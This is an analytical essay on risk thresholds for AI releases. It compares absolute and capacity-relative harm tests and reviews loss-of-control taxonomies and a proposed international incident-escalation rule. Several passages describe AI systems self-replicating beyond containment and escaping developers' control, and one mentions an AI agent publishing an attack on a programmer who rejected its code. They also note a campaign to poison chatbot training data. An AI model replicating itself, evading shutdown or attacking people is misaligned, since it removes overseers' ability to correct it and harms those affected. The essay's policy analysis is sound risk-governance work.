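One objection is that developers would take credit for public spending. If B's taxpayers buy the ventilators, the developer can save money on safeguards or sell a more capable model. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI asks governments to fund testing facilities and support manufacturing and surge capacity, all of which could make its own models safer to release. A defender of giving developers this credit can reply that a threshold should measure danger, whoever paid to reduce it. An insurer charges less for a house near a fire station, although the owner didn't build the station. That is right about measurement, but a developer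 can also reduce the hazard, and the people who paid for the ventilators may not want to use them up on its behalf. A fair rule would let the government decide whether to offer its spare capacity, and charge developers for the part they rely on.

Protection can also lapse when budgets fall. A new government may stop maintaining equipment or let trained staff leave while the model remains available. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can restore the safeguards it relaxed. It can't do this once it has released the weights, so an open release should get credit only for defences that are hard to undo, such as software patches that users have already installed, and not for a stockpile of antidote that expires in five years.

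Poorer countries could end up with most of the remaining risk. If developers earn credit for defences in rich countries, they may release models whose harms those countries can handle but poorer ones can't. Some defences also help people abroad. OpenAI says qualified applicants anywhere can join its Rosalind programme, and the UK expects its laboratory to improve resilience in other countries as well as at home. But a vaccine developed quickly in Britain will not help people in a country that can't buy or distribute it.

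Using the weakest country above a minimum size as the reference society would change developers' incentives. In the example with three countries, Small can treat 500 patients and Large can treat 50,000. Another 500 places would double Small's capacity and halve its ratio for the second model from 8 to 4, but would raise Large's capacity by only 1%. A developer seeking credit would therefore get far more by helping Small. Small would still need another 3,000 places to bring its ratio down to 1, so the developer might decide that better safeguards were cheaper, which would also be a good result.

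The most serious objection is that developers will relax safeguards before anyone has proved that the defences work. A developer can change its policy in a day, but a laboratory takes years to build, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to count it as a defence once it is announced. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause as evidence that voluntary promises may not last. They quote a policy director at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who feared that without firm thresholds risk could rise gradually in a "frog-boiling effect". Anthropic said it was responding to competition, not to better defences, so this isn't an example of a developer counting defences too early. But a company that can revise its own thresholds could also decide for itself when society is ready.

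Supporters of credit can answer that the order is easy to fix by building and testing the defence before changing the threshold. Staged release suits this approach because it gives defenders time before everyone has access. But the public then waits longer for a useful model, perhaps because of a delay in a government department that the developer can't influence.

### Conditions for giving credit

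Independent tests would deal with much of this. Suppose B buys its 1,700 ventilators, and the developer divides 2,000 patients by 2,100 machines to get an H / R of 0.95. An independent team then holds an unannounced exercise and finds that B has enough trained staff for only 900 of the new machines. B's real capacity is therefore 1,300, and H / R is 1.54. The developer would have released the model because B had ordered enough machines, but the test result would have stopped the release. The team should test every step from the first emergency call to the hospital bed, since there may be too few ambulances or, as after Hurricane Sandy, staff may be unable to get to work.

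The credit should also expire. If it lasted a year and nobody repeated the exercise, the rule would again use B's original 400 ventilators, and the ratio would return to 5. The developer would therefore have a reason to press for another test, and perhaps to help pay for it. But the developer should not choose the testers or pay them directly, because that would give them a reason to find that B was ready.

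Some of these conditions also make sense under an absolute threshold, for defences that reduce H. For example, a law requiring suppliers to check their customers lowers the number of patients only if suppliers obey it. Testers could place suspicious orders under false names, using harmless substitutes where necessary, and count how many get through. If half do, the developer should not assume that the law leaves the attackers with only 40% of the gas.

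## Irreversible and slow harms, and rules that combine both tests

In the gas attack, people are injured, hospitals treat as many as they can, and the country eventually recovers. Some AI harms might not follow that course. The worst would leave nobody to respond. Others might build up too slowly for anyone to call them an attack, or weaken the institutions that would have to deal with them.

### Extinction and loss of control

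Human extinction triggers both rules. The deaths would exceed any H* a developer might choose. With nobody left to treat anyone, R would fall to zero, so H / R would exceed any k. Country A's extra ventilators wouldn't change this, so an index of coping capacity adds little to the classification.

Society's capacity to respond affects how likely extinction is. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, a 10% chance of then spreading worldwide, and a 1% chance of then killing everyone. The chance of extinction is 0.01%,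 and a better response that halved the chance of worldwide spread would reduce it to 0.005%. Vaccines and hospitals therefore belong in the likelihood half of a risk threshold for extinction, because they can't make extinction any less severe.

Losing control of an AI system is not always permanent. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts these losses by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in extinction.

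R matters a good deal for the bounded kind. If an AI system copies itself onto 800 new computers a day and engineers can find and clear 1,000, they will eventually get rid of it. If it copies itself onto 1,200 a day, they will fall further behind every day, and the event may not stay bounded.

Stix and colleagues set an absolute threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic damage between a deviation and a bounded loss. They based it on the US government's 2011 figure of $1 billion for a nationally significant cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. They also used economic damage to measure how hard an event is to interrupt, with the same estimate for both scales. Their chart therefore can't show a harm that has done little economic damage so far but is almost impossible to stop, which is the case where a capacity test would be most useful. Stix and colleagues recognise the problem and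 suggest research on cases where the amount of damage doesn't match the difficulty of interrupting it. Their data were limited, since only 12 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios they found were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those 12 were extinction scenarios.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", which can exist before any harm occurs. Society is in this state when an advanced AI system has enough capability, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them for itself. Loss of control then requires only a catalyst, such as misalignment (the system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction.

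So far, the definition of H has depended on the model's capability and the society it affects, but the harm a model could do by itself also depends on what people let it do. A model that only answers questions about a power grid is less dangerous than the same model with permission to operate the grid. A developer or customer can therefore reduce H by withholding permissions, even if the model's capability stays the same. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, but they expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode such limits.

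Stix and colleagues argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports, since the number of paths doesn't determine how likely each one is. If the yearly chance of a catalyst that gets past every safeguard is 1%, society has about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, society has a 99% chance. Stix and colleagues deliberately don't estimate the risk. The state of vulnerability is also hard to use as a threshold, because it requires "sufficient" capability and access to cause a loss of control, and nobody has yet worked out how much that is.

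### Small harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the focus on a single disastrous event leaves out another route to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

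Suppose attackers use AI to disable the computers of 12 clinics a month, one at a time, and a region's engineers can restore 10 a month. The number of clinics offline grows by two each month and reaches 40 after 20 months. A limit on single incidents would never trigger during this build-up, because each incident affects only one clinic. A capacity-relative rule that compared the monthly load with the monthly capacity would trigger in the first month, because H / R is 12 / 10, or 1.2.

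An absolute rule could instead add up the incidents, which would total 240 after 20 months. But the total would be the same in a region whose engineers could restore 15 clinics a month and had no backlog. The capacity test better separates a nuisance from a growing emergency, provided that the harm can be repaired and the rule-maker counts both repairs and new damage.

Many slow harms are harder to count. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, call this a standing condition, with no clear beginning or end. A rule that triggers whenever the harm exists would trigger permanently, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept that some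 fraud will always occur and sound the alarm when losses rise abnormally above a baseline.

This would catch a sudden jump but could miss a slow rise if the baseline keeps moving up. For example, if a harm grows by 2% a month and the rule allows 5% above the previous month, the harm will more than triple in five years without triggering the rule. A limit based on capacity, such as the number of people that mental health services can see, would not rise with the harm. But nobody knows how many of the 500,000 need treatment, or how many would have needed it without ChatGPT, so applying this limit would first require a useful estimate of H.

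### When AI weakens the response

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. In a healthier society, the same cyberattack might have caused severe but brief disruption.

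Both the load and the capacity change in this story. To see how much each matters, suppose AI-enabled attacks could leave a country with 600 emergencies a week, and its services can handle 1,000. H* is 1,000 and k is 1. The table compares what happens if the load rises by 10% a year, if capacity falls by 10% a year, and if both happen.

| Change each year | H after 3 years | R after 3 years | H / R after 3 years | Capacity-relative rule triggers | Absolute rule triggers |
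|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load rises | 799 | 1,000 | 0.80 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Capacity falls | 600 | 729 | 0.82 | Year 5 | Never |
| Both | 799 | 729 | 1.10 | Year 3 | Year 6 |

When both change, the capacity-relative rule gives three more years of warning than the absolute one. When only capacity falls, the absolute rule gives no warning. But these advantages depend on somebody measuring R every year. A developer that kept using the original figure of 1,000 would not notice the decline, and its capacity-relative rule would trigger no earlier than the absolute one.

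Keeping R up to date would be difficult, because trust and competent government are harder to measure than hospital beds. The pandemic studies found that countries where people trusted one another had fewer infections, which suggests that this kind of capacity is real. But the studies don't measure how many emergencies a given loss of trust would add.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, make a related argument about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They complain that researchers concentrate on spectacular hazards and neglect the weaknesses that could let a lesser hazard become terminal. Their formula is:

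**Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure**

This extends the disaster researchers' equation to the survival of humanity. Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, some result from a failure to act, some result from badly designed action, and some are created on purpose. For a threshold, this means vulnerability can rise or R can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

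One of their examples also shows why a single ratio can mislead. AI surveillance might help catch someone engineering a pandemic. It might also help a repressive government find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear weapons that deter an attack only because they are hidden. The same tool would lower H / R for a biological attack and raise it for a war. Even with a separate calculation for each threat, a developer would have to consider how one threat affects another.

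It is less clear that slow damage could cause a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world largely recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh also accepts that it is uncertain how the disruptions would interact, and calls for simulations and better monitoring. The accumulative view is therefore a good reason to count load over time and keep measuring R, even for someone who doubts that the result would be existential.

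### "And" rules and "or" rules

Each test misses cases that the other catches, so a rule-maker might want to use both. With "and", a case must pass both tests to trigger the rule. With "or", passing either is enough. Since the capacity-relative test triggers when H reaches k × R, each combination amounts to a single limit on H:

**"And" limit = the larger of H\* and k × R**

**"Or" limit = the smaller of H\* and k × R**

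The table uses the Disaster Deficit Index's 2008 figures for Honduras and Mexico as test cases, plus two invented losses for Honduras. H is the government's loss, R is the money it could raise, H* is $10 billion, and k is 1. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | H | R | "And" limit | "Or" limit | Which rules trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, estimated loss | 4.0 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | "Or" only |
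| Mexico, estimated loss | 17.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 10 | "Or" only |
| Honduras, larger loss | 17.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | Both |
| Honduras, smaller loss | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 | Neither |

The "and" rule excludes a disaster that would cost Honduras seven times what its government could raise, because the loss is too small by world standards. It also excludes Mexico's much larger loss, because Mexico could pay for it. The "or" rule includes both.

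The two rules also differ in how far an overestimate of capacity can raise the limit. Suppose a developer claims that Honduras could raise $50 billion. The "or" limit would rise from $0.6 billion to the fixed amount of $10 billion, and no further. The "and" limit would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion, and a higher claim would raise it more. Since nobody can yet measure R well, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate it, this is a strong argument for "or" when the rule decides whether a model needs safeguards.

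The drawback is that more models would need them, including some that threaten only one small country. As with any rule based on the weakest country, the rule-maker would have to set a minimum size for the reference society.

An "and" rule makes more sense when the response is scarce or drastic. The World Health Organization, for example, declares a pandemic emergency only when a disease meets every condition. The EU Solidarity Fund uses an "or" rule, under which damage qualifies if it exceeds either a fixed sum or a share of national income. A developer could use an "or" rule to decide when to add safeguards and an "and" rule to decide when to stop developing a model.

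OpenAI uses an "and" rule: a risk must meet all five of its criteria. These include an absolute severity threshold and a loose test of capacity, which requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. The Honduran disaster would fall far below the severity threshold. Slow damage to thousands of clinics might fail the capacity test if a remedy existed, even if there were far too few engineers to apply it.

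The rule could be narrower. Its capacity test contains an "or", so sudden harm meets it however well society can cope. An instant loss of $300 billion would therefore pass both tests even in a country rich enough to absorb it, but a strict "and" rule would exclude that case.

### A rule for incidents that have already happened

The escalation proposal that Gomez and colleagues published in April 2026 is a detailed attempt to combine several tests for AI. It is meant to help governments and developers decide when an AI incident needs an international response. There are three possible results: escalate, send an alert, or take no international action. The checks run in this order:

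1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. **Scope.** Is this kind of system covered?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it can still correct the system or shut it down.
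4. **Pattern.** If the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, assess them together. The time limit is about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of cause.
5. **Severity.** Escalate if any one type of harm reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread.** Escalate if the incident has already harmed people in two or more countries. If it is still spreading across borders, escalate if stopping it needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
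7. **Irreversibility.** Escalate if permanent harm in one country has consequences for others, even if the incident itself has stopped spreading.
8. **Near miss.** Send an alert if people narrowly avoided severe harm and the same failure could affect other systems.

Once an incident passes the first two checks, one positive answer is usually enough, so this is mainly an "or" rule. The severity check measures harm in absolute terms, while the sixth check covers whether the affected country has the capacity to respond adequately. A shortfall in capacity justifies only an alert, and Gomez and colleagues admit that nobody can apply this part yet because the national data don't exist. They want countries to report their capacity in advance, as 196 countries already do for health emergencies under the International Health Regulations.

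Gomez and colleagues take a more original approach to irreversibility. They ask whether anyone can stop the harmful process, whether the people responsible can regain control of the system, whether those people can restore it to its earlier technical state, and whether society can return to how it was. For each question, the researchers score the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). If nobody can regain control, the last two questions automatically score 1. Because the true scores may not be known for years, the first assessment uses the worst score consistent with the evidence.

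They apply this to the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that publish disinformation for AI companies to collect as training data. In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time. Companies can block the sites, but new ones appear. No single organisation controls all the models that have already learned from them, retraining every model would be extremely expensive, and nobody knows how to restore the lost public trust.

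Whether harm is irreversible depends partly on a society's capacity to repair it. Gomez and colleagues treat damage as irreversible if repairing it would take too much time or money, and note that a rich country may find a repair feasible when a poorer one does not. The same harm could therefore be reversible in one country and irreversible in another. A developer that called its threshold absolute but included the word "irreversible" would still have to choose which society's capacity to judge the harm against.

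### The ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried out the checks on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| Russian influence campaign used AI-generated news and video | Escalate | Severity, as a group of incidents |
| Pravda network tried to contaminate AI training data | Escalate | Severity, as part of the same group |
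| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Spread |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
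| Israeli military used AI to select targets | Discard | Military systems out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |

They also changed some details to see whether the results would change. If the accused in the ricin case had received confirmed help from an AI system, the incident would have triggered immediate escalation. The Moltbook exposure, which included about 1.5 million access tokens, would have escalated if criminals had used the tokens to move money. Both new results seem right.

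Other results exposed faults in the test. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 for any single type of harm, although Grok users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, including some of children. Both cases escalated only because they crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity check is "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The time limits were also a problem because investigators linked the Russian incidents only months or years later, after the windows had closed. The test also excluded the Israeli case, potentially the most severe of the ten, because it was military, even though the proposal's stated scope excludes no type of system.

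The trial is useful for finding such problems, but it can't establish how accurate the rule is. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. None of the ten results depended on a country's capacity to respond, so the trial provides almost no evidence of how a capacity test would work in practice.

### From incidents to release decisions

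A developer deciding whether to release a model has no victims to count and no affected country to examine. It also has to estimate how likely the harm is, which an incident rule can leave out because the event has already happened. The developer therefore can't simply apply most of the eight checks before release. The immediate triggers come closest to working at that stage, since they don't wait for confirmed harm. But a developer that asks whether its model could give expert-level help with a weapon is using the kind of capability threshold that companies already use.

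The questions about irreversibility are more helpful. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask whether it could stop the model, regain control and repair the damage if something went wrong. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so the incident rule would define any later damage as irreversible. The same reasoning, applied mechanically before release, would rule out every open-weight model, including harmless ones, so the developer must also consider how much harm is possible and how likely it is.

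The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution, and Gomez and colleagues use their reasoning to justify starting from the worst plausible score. The same reasoning applies at least as well to model releases. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit but has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause 100 units of harm if the developer couldn't withdraw it. A six-month test would determine whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units.

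| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 − (0.2 × 100) | −10 |
| Test first, publish only if safe | 0.8 × (10 − 2) | 6.4 |
| Release now on the developer's computers, withdraw if dangerous | (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) | 7 |

The last row assumes that the developer would notice the danger early enough to limit the net loss to 5 units. If it noticed later and lost 20, the expected value would fall to 4, and testing first would be better. Incident reports can help a developer estimate that loss, because they record how long people took to notice earlier failures and what happened in the meantime.
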